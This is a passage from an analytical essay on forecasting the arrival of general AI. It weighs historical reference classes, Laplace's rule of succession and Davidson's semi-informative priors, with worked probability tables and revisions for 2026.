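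After allowing for scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold. This figure is much less certain than the experimental results because it relies on extrapolation from small models. But the experiments alone show that the benefits of scale and new ideas partly depend on each other. A team that trained only small models would have gained much less from the Transformer than one with more computation, and buying more computers would have wasted much of a team's money if it kept using the LSTM.

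This result is mixed evidence for the argument that AI research is unusually fast. It suggests that AI's rapid progress came largely from one idea and a huge increase in computation, and much less from the thousands of other papers. Such progress can continue as long as computation keeps growing and the idea keeps working.

### Why the index cannot settle the question

Suppose an index rises by 15 points every year while research effort triples.

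| Year | Points gained | Effort | Points per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 15 | 27 | 0.6 |

Each unit of effort yields a third as many points as it did the year before. A chart of the index would be a straight line, so it wouldn't show how much the field relies on growing effort.

The table also gives some idea of what would happen if effort stopped growing. Assume that research gets harder as the index rises, so that every 15 points make the next point three times as costly. If effort then stays at its present level, the total gain after *t* years is

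(15/ln 3) × ln(1 + *t* ln 3).

The index would rise by about 10 points in the first year, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. Progress would slow within a few years but would not stop.

All of this treats every point as an equal amount of progress, without good reason. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale. Benchmarks can usually show which of two systems is better, but not by how much.

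Measuring the same data in a different unit can reverse the result. According to Naam, about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. At that rate, 15 points a year would take the horizon from 1 hour to 8, then 64, then 512. Dividing the yearly gains of 7, 56 and 448 hours by efforts of 1, 3 and 9 gives 7, 19 and 50 hours per unit of effort. By this measure, research productivity is rising 2.7-fold a year.

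Measures of chip progress have the same ambiguity. Each researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, but research productivity had fallen 18-fold by Bloom's definition, which uses proportional growth. He and his colleagues chose that definition because economists usually want to know what keeps an economy growing at a steady percentage. For general AI, the relevant quantity would be the share of the remaining work that each unit of effort completes, which neither ECI points nor hours of task length measure.

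## Whether AI belongs with the historical cases

How long past sciences, inventions and conjectures took can help forecast general AI only if general AI resembles them. It resembles several kinds of case at once. It would be a machine that a research field set out to build, a technology that could transform work, and possibly the result of a single insight, like the proof of a conjecture. Each description puts it in a different reference class, with a different base rate.

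Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises whenever people can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on which they choose (Hájek, 2007, *The reference class problem is your problem too*). An insurer might know how often 50-year-old men live another ten years, how often smokers do, and how often marathon runners do. A customer who belongs to all three groups has three different rates. The insurer could look only at 50-year-old men who smoke and run marathons, but there are few of them, and a class that matched the customer in every respect would contain nobody else.

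Many philosophers had treated this as a problem for frequentists, who define an event's probability as how often it happens in some class. Hájek argued that it also affects the other main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief but place real limits on what a reasonable person can believe. He answered that probability is always conditional. The customer has one chance of survival given that he smokes and another given that he runs, but no single true chance. Hájek conceded that the insurer still has the practical problem of deciding which figure to use.

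An insurer can at least test its choice of reference class against what happens to thousands of customers. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. General AI is a single case whose outcome nobody knows, so a forecaster has to defend the choice of class by argument.

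### Rival classes for general AI

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his 2021 study, Davidson combined four classes, choosing some that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. His reviewers, including Hájek, proposed several more. The table lists his four classes, then two of theirs.

| Class | Examples | Historical record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Atomic bomb, antibiotics | Median of 75 years | Includes only successes |
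| Technologies that transform work and society | Farming, industrial machinery | Two in 10,000 years | Only two cases |
| Other ambitious technologies that researchers are working on now | Much longer lifespans, mind reading | Not yet known | May be easier or harder than general AI |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Poincaré conjecture | Half resolved in 117 years | A proof is not a machine |
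| Hard business problems | Driverless cars | No known count | Vague boundaries |
| Ancient ambitions | Immortality, teleportation, flying to the Moon | One success among the six that reviewers named | Nobody had a workable method for most of the period |

The rate for transformative technologies depends heavily on how one counts the years. Two in 10,000 years averages 1 in 5,000 a year, but technology changes much faster now than in ancient times. Davidson therefore assumed that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This raised his estimate for 1957 to between 1 in 40 and 1 in 130, roughly 40 to 125 times the simple average. He used the result only as an upper limit, since general AI is just one of the technologies that could transform society.

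Davidson used other technologies under development to check his method. If general AI has a good chance just because people are researching it, similar efforts should have a similar chance. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested testing this on mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts of events more than ten years ahead. Davidson supposed that researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. Ten technologies over ten years make 100 technology-years, so the average chance would be below 0.5% a year. He put little weight on the exact figure, because people can disagree about which ten technologies to include.

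The ancient ambitions look like the most pessimistic class to compare AI with. The reviewers' six examples were immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon. The word "cheaply" matters because physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from bismuth in a particle accelerator, at far more than the market price. Thousands of years of failure can be a poor guide to what will happen next. People imagined flying to the Moon in antiquity but made almost no progress until engineers developed large rockets, and then needed only a few decades. Whether general AI is more like the Moon flight or immortality depends on whether researchers now have a method that can work, which we can't tell from the age of the ambition.

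Driverless cars, a hard business problem, are a more mixed precedent. Companies missed many of their target dates, but some now sell driverless rides in several cities. A forecaster could reasonably cite this case as evidence either that announced dates are unreliable or that persistent investment succeeds.

### The argument for including AI

Davidson gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build. The argument for putting general AI in this class has three premises:

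1. AI is a research field, and general AI is one of its stated goals.
2. Experts think that the goal is feasible.
3. Past fields with such goals succeeded at a rate that forecasters can use.

*Conclusion:* forecasters can use that rate for general AI.

The Dartmouth proposal supports the claim that the goal of AI research is general AI, as do statements from several of today's largest laboratories that they are trying to build it. But many researchers in the intervening decades had narrower aims, such as recognising speech or diagnosing infections. A critic could say that the field has not spent 70 years pursuing general AI in the way that the Manhattan Project pursued the bomb.

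A defender can answer that the class requires a serious effort, not a unanimous one. This is a good answer, but it weakens the slow argument, because if only a small part of the field was trying to build general AI for most of its history, 70 years without success is weaker evidence that the goal is hard.

The claim about feasibility relies on expert opinion. Davidson cites a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace in which many AI researchers thought human-level AI possible within a few decades. The economist Robin Hanson, who also reviewed Davidson's study, distrusts such answers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he noted that researchers in one survey gave dates about twice as far away when asked when most people would lose their jobs than when asked when computers could do almost everything. He thinks people are overconfident about distant events because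 they picture them abstractly and leave out the messy details.

Hanson's objection is a good reason to distrust the dates, but the premise only requires general AI to be possible. Human brains already do what a general AI would have to do, so the main doubt is whether people can build a machine that does the same.

The feasibility test is a bigger problem for the historical cases. Davidson starts the clock for nuclear energy in 1930, but in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". If the class contains only goals that experts thought feasible from the start, nuclear energy may not qualify. Removing it raises the median of Davidson's list only from 75 years to 77.5, but the list would lose its fastest case and its clearest example of a first working device.

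The third premise is the weakest, because the list leaves out failures and its durations range from 15 to 148 years. But the list can still support loose limits, and Davidson did not use it to calculate a precise rate. He thought the record of science and engineering justified giving general AI at least a 5% chance within its first 50 years of effort, and he would not have gone above 50%. The list is evidence against the views that general AI is practically impossible or that it was almost certain to arrive by 2006, but it does not help in choosing between 2035 and 2075 as the arrival date.

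### Effort, natural examples and the number of problems

Even if general AI belongs in the class, it may differ from the other members in ways that change how long it takes. One claimed difference is that effort in AI has grown much faster than in a typical field, where Davidson puts the growth in researchers at about 4% a year. In a field that has always grown at a rate *g*, the share of all its work that falls in the latest ten years is

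1 − (1 + *g*)^(−10).

If a field's output grows 4% a year, about a third of all its work was done in the last ten years. At 26%, the recent growth rate of papers at the leading AI conferences, the share is 90%. AI did not grow that fast in every decade, so its true share is lower, but its 70 years of research still include much less early work than you would expect from a field that old.

This makes AI unusual but not unique. The Manhattan Project, already one of the historical cases, grew from a few small research groups to more than 100,000 workers within about three years. Rapid growth also does not guarantee success. The United States greatly increased its spending on cancer research after 1971, and doctors can now cure some cancers, but nobody has found a general cure.

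Another claimed difference is that AI researchers have a natural example to copy, the human brain. Some of the historical cases had one too. People watched birds for thousands of years before Cayley drew an aircraft with fixed wings, and inventors who tried to imitate flapping mostly failed. Physicists had the Sun as an example of fusion, but after about 75 years they have not obtained useful power from fusion, partly because no laboratory can use gravity to hold the fuel together as the Sun does. A natural example proves that something is possible, but engineers may need an entirely different way to do it.

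The brain might also indicate how much computation a general AI needs. Davidson considered how much computation a person's brain does in its first 30 years, and how much evolution needed to produce the brain. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common rough estimate for the brain, 30 years comes to about 10²⁴ operations. He thought the lifetime figure was probably too low and the evolutionary one too high. The lifetime figure has been too low for the methods used so far. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-4 was not a general AI. The evolutionary figure is so much larger that the two figures together do very little to narrow down when general AI might arrive.

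General ability may also be many problems instead of one. According to AI Impacts, Hanson thinks intelligence consists mainly of many tools, none fully general. He compares intelligence to living organisms and industrial economies, which improve through many small changes, and he doubted in 2019 that engineers could reproduce everything an insect does in a complicated environment. If he is right, building general AI is more like industrialising a country than building the first aeroplane.

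The number of problems can make a large difference. If general AI requires solutions to five independent problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved within 70 years, the chance of solving all five in that time is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the problems are probably not independent. The same kind of training has enabled language models to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, so one method may solve several of them together. This has limits, since METR found that the same models were poor at designing new tests and scoring philosophical arguments.

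Davidson tried models in which researchers must reach several goals, in some versions one after another. This lowered the chance of general AI in the early decades, but after about 50 years the chance of success in the next year was within a factor of two of what his simpler model gave. By then researchers might have reached all but one of the goals, and Davidson does not assume how many remain. Someone who knows that several hard problems are still open would have reason to expect a longer wait than these models imply.

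### AI that does AI research

The most distinctive claim about AI is that it can increasingly do its own research. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design faster chips for decades. Yet the chip industry came to need 18 times as much research effort to keep up its rate of progress, so a field can have this kind of help and still need ever more researchers. AI would be different if it could replace most of the researchers.

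AI companies' own data suggest that AI now does a substantial amount of AI research. OpenAI estimates that its agents now succeed at 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks. METR attributed most of the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability index to the use of AI, but it relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

However, Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, though this too is a company's judgement of its own work. The two Anthropic findings are compatible, because if AI caused three quarters of the increase on the index, it would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and other changes would account for the rest of the increase.

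Doubling the pace of research is also harder than a 46% success rate might suggest. If AI instantly does work that used to take a share *f* of the total time, and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, so AI would have to eliminate half of the total time to double the pace. That total includes the tasks that agents can complete, but also waiting for experiments to run, choosing what to study and checking the agents' results.

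Even a lasting doubling would not necessarily lead to further acceleration. Suppose one improvement takes a year and the next improvement of the same size needs 30% more work. If the first makes research 20% faster, the next takes 1.3/1.2 years, or about 13 months, and progress slows unless the company adds people or computers. If the first makes research 40% faster, the next takes about 11 months. If that pattern continues, each improvement arrives sooner than the one before it, even if the company adds no people or computers.

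Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback had not yet reached this point. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published a month later, doesn't contradict them, because a company can speed up while its spending rises and each improvement still makes the next one harder. For now, automation is a reason to expect AI to move faster than a typical historical case, but there is no good evidence that AI has escaped the diminishing returns that other fields faced. Automation is also the difference most likely to grow, and a base rate from fields in which people did all the research doesn't account for that.

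### Treating AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations adopting them. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

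Most of this argument concerns wide use, so one could accept it and still expect somebody to build a general AI soon, just as power stations existed long before most factories had electric motors. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption can hold back the technology itself. Developers of driverless cars had to collect experience on real roads and could expand only as they showed that the cars were safe. If many jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, AI developers may likewise have to wait for experience from real workplaces.

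This applies less to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer within minutes and developers can create as many practice problems as they need. The normal technology thesis is therefore more convincing for medicine or management than for AI research, much of which is programming. If AI research is largely automated first, it could produce systems that learn other jobs from much less experience.

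Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from how innovation usually happens. He calls progress "lumpy" if most of it comes from a few large advances. In the interview with AI Impacts, he argued that progress is not very lumpy in most areas, including AI. As evidence, he cited the gradual improvement of locomotives since about 1800. He also cited the distribution of citations, which looks much the same in every academic field, with the most-cited papers receiving only a small share of the total.

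Lumpiness matters because it determines how likely an early surprise is. Suppose general AI is 200 years away on average, a figure Hanson used as an illustration. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%. Now suppose it needs 100 separate steps, each taking two years on average and equally likely to end at any moment. The standard deviation of the total is 200/√100, or 20 years. General AI would very probably arrive between 160 and 240 years from now, with practically no chance of it arriving next year.

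AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps and found none in AI, which supports Hanson on this point. Even the Transformer's advantage appeared gradually, as researchers trained larger models. Citations are weaker evidence because they measure how much attention a paper gets, not how much it improved any machine.

Gradual progress can still be fast. If each of the 100 steps took a month instead of two years, the whole sequence would take a little over eight years. Hanson's view in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away therefore needed separate evidence about how much work remained and how quickly researchers were doing it. He relied on experienced AI researchers, who he said agreed that they were not close. He also thought the boom of that time looked like earlier ones, and his example of an impressive system was AlphaGo, which played a single board game. The best systems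 of 2026 can complete some tasks that take a person about a week, so his estimate needs new evidence even if he was right about lumpiness.

### The dispute over the outside view

Forecasters often call reasoning from past cases the "outside view" and reasoning from the details of the case at hand the "inside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommended that people stop using both terms. "Outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class, a method with good evidence behind it. Kokotajlo found that people also used the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

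Kokotajlo worried that people use the good reputation of reference classes to support weaker methods. Someone might say that general AI is unlikely "on the outside view" when they mean only that it seems strange to them. He did not object to using past cases, and he named Davidson's four classes as genuine reference classes. But he distinguished a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on a few cases and looser similarities. He also rejected the claim that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen a general AI develop. He thought this lack of precedent was a reason against relying on it, since the method works best when there are many similar past cases.

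Some readers thought he had gone too far. One replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that the better remedy is to ask what someone means. Another defended the broad distinction because outside-view methods look for patterns while inside-view methods look for mechanisms. Both replies have merit, but neither reader claimed that a pattern drawn from a handful of cases deserves as much confidence as one drawn from hundreds.

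Much of what is called a base rate for general AI is closer to an analogy under Kokotajlo's distinction between the two. The two transformative revolutions are too few to form a useful class, and the 11 durations for ambitious technologies come from a hand-picked list with inconsistent endpoints. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do, so he offered his result as a starting point for people to revise using that evidence.

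## From years of failure to a probability of success

A reference class gives a forecaster some idea of how hard a goal was before anybody tried to reach it. For general AI, the forecaster also knows that researchers have been trying since 1956 and have not succeeded. To combine the two, the forecaster needs a rule that turns a run of failures into a probability. The best-known rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

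### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on every day so far. Dividing the number of successes by the number of days gives 100%, even after just two sunrises. Laplace instead treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and supposed that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. It follows that after *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is

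(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the extra numbers as two "virtual" trials, one success and one failure, which the forecaster adds to the real record. The virtual trials stop the estimate from reaching 0 or 1, however short the record is.

For AI, each year is a trial and there have been no successes, so after *n* failures the chance of success next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting from the end of 1956, there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026 if nobody builds a general AI before then. The chance for 2027 is therefore 1/72, or 1.4%. If 2027 fails too, the chance for 2028 is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all ten years from 2027 to 2036 fail is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance of success within those ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

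These figures look reasonable, but the rule gives absurd results for the 1950s. Before the first trial, *n* is zero and the chance of success is 1/2. The chance of success within the first ten years is 1 − (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11), or 91%. The chance of seventy failures in a row would have been only 1 in 71.

The early figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. Davidson calculates that the chance of success within ten years is 83% if each trial lasts two years, and 99% if each lasts a month.

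The early figures still affect today's estimate, because the rule includes no reason for doubt other than the 70 failures. If the forecaster had started with a more sensible estimate and counted the same failures, today's estimate would be lower too. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for one month. Laplace's rule implies that it will probably last about another month, but anyone who knows how long buildings usually stand would expect decades.

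### Davidson's correction

Davidson kept the idea of virtual trials but let the forecaster choose how many there are. The choice has two parts. The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, is the chance of success that the forecaster assigns to the first year of effort. The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how slowly failures change that estimate. If a share 1/*N* of the virtual trials are successes, there must be *vN* virtual trials in all. After *n* real failures, the share of successes is *v*/(*vN* + *n*), so the chance of success in the next trial is

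1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of work fail. With *v* = 0.1 the estimate falls to 1/600, with *v* = 1 to 1/150, and with *v* = 10 only to 1/105. Davidson thought the first drop much too large, because 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100. He thought the last drop too small, and preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. He credits Hájek and another reviewer, Jeremy Strasser, with connecting the choice of *v* to reference classes. If general AI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident in the starting estimate and use a large *v*. The classes for general AI give different estimates, which favours a small *v*.

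With *v* = 1, the chance of success over several years has a simple form. The chance that the next *m* years all fail is

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. This leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), so the chance of success within *m* years is

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

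In a new field, where *n* is zero, this probability reaches 50% after *N* − 1 years. So *N* is one more than the median number of years the forecaster would have expected the work to take.

Davidson used his four reference classes to choose a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The central estimate gives a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort. He then asked how likely general AI was by the end of 2036, given 64 failures by the end of 2020. With *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches his figure. Epoch AI gives 4% as his first-trial probability, apparently confusing it with his result for 2036.

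In his version, the probability also doesn't depend on the length of a trial. If each trial is a month and the median stays at 299 years, *N* becomes 3,589, *n* becomes 768 and *m* becomes 192. The chance by 2036 is then 192/4,548, or 4.2% again.

### The calculation at the end of 2026

The table updates the calculation to the end of 2026, with *n* = 70 and *v* = 1. Its figures are calculated from the formula, and Davidson did not publish them.

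| First-trial probability | Median for a new field (years) | Chance within ten years | Chance by 2100 | Further years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 12.3% | 51% | 71 |
| 1/50 | 49 | 7.8% | 38% | 119 |
| 1/76 | 75 | 6.5% | 34% | 145 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 5.6% | 30% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2.6% | 17% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 0.9% | 6% | 1,069 |

The row for 1/76 uses the median of 75 years from the list of 11 ambitious technologies. That list leaves out failures, so 6.5% is probably too high for the class it is supposed to represent.

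The ten years from the end of 2026 also end in 2036, so the 2.6% in the row for 1/300 replaces the 4.2% figure from 2021. It is lower mainly because six of the sixteen years have passed.

The last column is consistent with the others, even though a 6.5% chance within ten years goes with a median wait of 145 years. The formula spreads the remaining probability very thinly over the distant future, because 70 years of failure leave open the possibility that the goal is extremely hard. The formula also sets no date by which success must come, and it cannot represent a belief that general AI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070.

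The 70 years of failure contribute less to the low figures than people who cite those years might think. With *N* = 300, the failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. A forecaster who starts from 1/300 would have given 70 straight failures an 81% chance, so seeing them should change the forecast little. With *N* = 100, the yearly chance falls further, from 1/100 to 1/170, but still by less than half. To get a chance below 1% for the next ten years, a forecaster has to believe that general AI looked likely to take many centuries even before anybody had tried to build it. The length of AI's history does not justify that belief, so the slow argument needs other support.

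The failures do help a forecaster who is unsure which *N* to use. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to 1/100 and 1/1000. The first value implied a 61% chance of no success by the end of 2020, and the second a 94% chance. Since there was no success, Bayes' theorem changes the weights to 39% and 61%. In Davidson's calculation, this change lowers the chance of general AI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%.

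The same reasoning applies to the possibility that nobody can build a general AI. If someone gave this a weight of 20% in 1956 and otherwise used a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight would have risen only to 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it would have risen to 67%. Davidson thought such a large shift implausible and took it as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities.

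### When to start counting

The formula leaves out failures before its starting date, so the date should mark when serious attempts began. Besides 1956, one could choose 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of nerve cells as logical switches, or 2012, when deep learning became the dominant approach. For each date, the next table shows the formula's chance of success in the ten years after the end of 2026, again with *v* = 1.

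| First-trial probability | From 1943 (83 failures) | From 1956 (70 failures) | From 2012 (14 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 10.6% | 12.3% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 7.0% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| 1/100 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Moving the start date from 1956 to 1943 hardly changes the result. Moving it to 2012 changes the result a great deal if the first-trial probability is high, but only a little if it is 1/300, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from either 14 failures or 70. The 40% in the first row comes almost entirely from Laplace's assumption that a new field has an even chance of success in its first year.

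A forecaster who starts from 2012 should also reconsider *N*. With *v* = 1, the formula depends only on the sum of *N* and *n*, so dropping 56 failures has the same effect as lowering *N* by 56. Someone who thinks deep learning is effectively a new field still has to decide how hard general AI looked in 2012, after other methods had failed for decades. If they choose a larger *N* for that reason, they partly offset the effect of dropping the failures.

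One can also argue for a much earlier start, because people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Starting in 5000 BC and counting every year equally reduces the chance of general AI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson corrected for the slower pace of ancient technology, as he had for transformative technologies. When he weighted each year by its population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this lowered his estimate only from 4.2% to about 3%.

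### Counting effort instead of years

Counting calendar years treats 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, as equal to 2026. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two measures of effort. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He used percentages instead of fixed amounts partly because research tends to get harder as a field advances, and partly because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort general AI would take.

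His estimates of the chance of general AI by 2036, made from the end of 2020, were as follows.

| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The start in 2000 is roughly when $1 billion could first buy machines with about as much computing power as a human brain.

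With researcher-years as the unit, a field whose effort grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year. Davidson assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, and set the first-trial probability so that the results for such a field stayed the same as before. He assumed 11% growth for AI, so a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 past years become 160 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40 new chances. With *N* = 300, the probability of success by 2036 is 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

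Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but the added chances have the greater effect when *N* is large. If AI had always grown extremely fast, *N* would be negligible compared with the number of trials, and the probability of success would approach a limit of 16/80, or 20%, because 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 were still to come. The probability can exceed 20% only if growth speeds up, so that more than a fifth of the trials fall in those 16 years.

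At the end of 2026, the same growth rate of 11% gives a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 2.6% when each calendar year counts as one trial. But AI has grown faster recently. Suppose that research effort has grown by 26% a year since 2014, as the number of papers at leading conferences did until 2024, and that it keeps growing at this rate until 2036. Each of those years then counts as about 5.5 trials, and the chance rises to roughly 10%. This calculation assumes that papers are a fair measure of effort and that total effort will grow tenfold in the next decade.

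For computation, Davidson started from the largest training run of 2020, the language model GPT-3's, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost $4.6 million. He expected that by 2036 a dollar would buy 100 times as much computation and spending on the largest run would reach between $100 million and $100 billion. The largest run would then use between 2,000 and 2 million times as much computation as GPT-3's.

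He still needed a first-trial probability, so he averaged four approaches. One assumes that general AI has an even chance of arriving by the time developers use as much computation as evolution did. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated that amount at 10⁴¹ operations. The count starts at 10²¹ operations, about what a human brain does in two weeks, so there are 20 tenfold increases between the two. GPT-3 had covered about 2.5 of them, and under the higher spending forecast developers would cover another 6.3 by 2036. This approach therefore gives a 22% chance of general AI by 2036, or 6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3).

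Another approach puts the median at 10²⁴ operations, the amount in 30 years of one person's brain activity. This is a far more optimistic view of what general AI requires, yet the approach gave a lower probability, 16% for the same spending, because it starts counting in 1956 and so includes many more failures. When the more pessimistic assumption about difficulty gives the more optimistic forecast, the starting date probably has too much influence on the result.

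The growth forecasts also look low in hindsight. If training computation keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated it had since 2010, it would reach the higher of the two forecasts for 2036 by about 2030. Using that rate in 2021 would have given a higher probability. Ho and colleagues attributed most of the past improvement in language models to scale, which supports using computation as the unit, but the method also assumes that each further 1% increase in computation brings general AI closer by the same amount.

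Davidson's final estimate combined the three units, some late starting dates and a 10% initial probability that general AI is impossible. The result was an 8% probability of general AI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100.

### A constant chance and a single success

The formula assumes that every trial has the same true chance of success, and that only the forecaster's estimate of it falls. This makes 1957 the most likely single year for general AI to have arrived. But researchers that year lacked the computers and methods for it, so their failure is weak evidence about later years.

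Davidson accepted that the assumption is unrealistic and discussed it at length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser. A forecaster could start counting later, for example in 1966, to allow time for the early steps. Davidson also used his models in which general AI requires several independent parts, keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25% so that only the timing could differ. The chance of success by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with 100. It rose because success in the first few decades had become very unlikely, which left more of the 25% for later decades.

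This is a good defence of the mathematics, but these models use only the fact that at least one part is missing. Suppose a forecaster knew in 2020 that three independent parts were still missing after 64 years of work on each. Laplace's rule gives each part a 20% chance of completion by 2036, so the chance of completing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This result is the same whether researchers have already finished two other parts or 997. It would be much higher if one advance could supply all three, but the formula doesn't account for how many problems remain or whether they share a solution.

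The formula also needs a clear moment of success, because it counts each year as either a success or a failure. But AI programs might match people at mathematics years before they match them at management, and observers could disagree for a long time about whether the programs could do "virtually any" cognitive task, as Davidson's definition requires. Davidson concedes that his judgements about *N* would probably not change if the definition were slightly easier or harder to meet, although the true waiting time might change by years.

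A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, on the forum LessWrong, made a more basic objection. They accepted a series of trials as a reasonable simplification, but denied that a "first trial" is clearly defined or has a sensible probability. They also saw no reason why that probability should affect all later trials, and called the result "useless".

The first half of this objection is easy to answer, because a forecaster does not need a considered opinion about the chance of success in 1957 alone, which hardly anyone has. With *v* = 1, *N* follows from how many years the work seemed likely to take. Davidson mostly chose his values this way, by asking what chance of success seemed reasonable over 50 or 100 years. The second half is stronger, because a guess about a whole century determines the chance in each year only if one accepts the formula's shape. Davidson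 argued that other reasonable shapes would change the chance of success by 2036 by less than a factor of two, but he called his detailed argument for this weak and inconclusive.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A person might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they have tested thousands of times and to a bent coin they have never seen. The number of virtual successes partly captures the difference, since a run of tails would change the second estimate much faster than the first. The estimate of 8% by 2036 is clearly more like the one for the bent coin, and the range from 1% to 18% is a better guide than the central figure.

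Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by complaining about mathematical papers that make readers dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. Davidson's published report states early on that the first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest to pin down. But readers have to follow separate arguments from four reference classes to learn why it is 1/300 and not 1/100, which would roughly double the result.

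### Evidence the formula leaves out

Davidson's 8% is his answer for a person in a thought experiment, who goes into isolation when AI research begins. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computation the field has, and whether anybody has built a general AI. They learn nothing about what AI programs can do or what AI researchers expect.

In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then far from general. He wrote that if readers were sure nobody would build a general AI by 2025, the chance of one by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Nobody has built one, so 4.6% is now the more relevant figure.

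A 3% or 5% chance of general AI by 2036 is therefore what someone should believe if they know about the years of failure and the growth in effort but have never heard of a large language model. It does not show that general AI is unlikely to arrive by then, because it leaves out the evidence available in 2026 about the week-long tasks that the best models can finish, the research that AI agents do, and the judgement tasks that the same models do poorly.

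Bayes' theorem gives the size of the revision. Suppose systems like today's are ten times as likely to exist when general AI is less than ten years away as when it is further off. A starting chance of 5.6% means odds of about 1 to 17. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 17, or a chance of 37%. Starting from 2.6% gives 21%. If today's systems are only twice as likely, the results are 11% and 5%.

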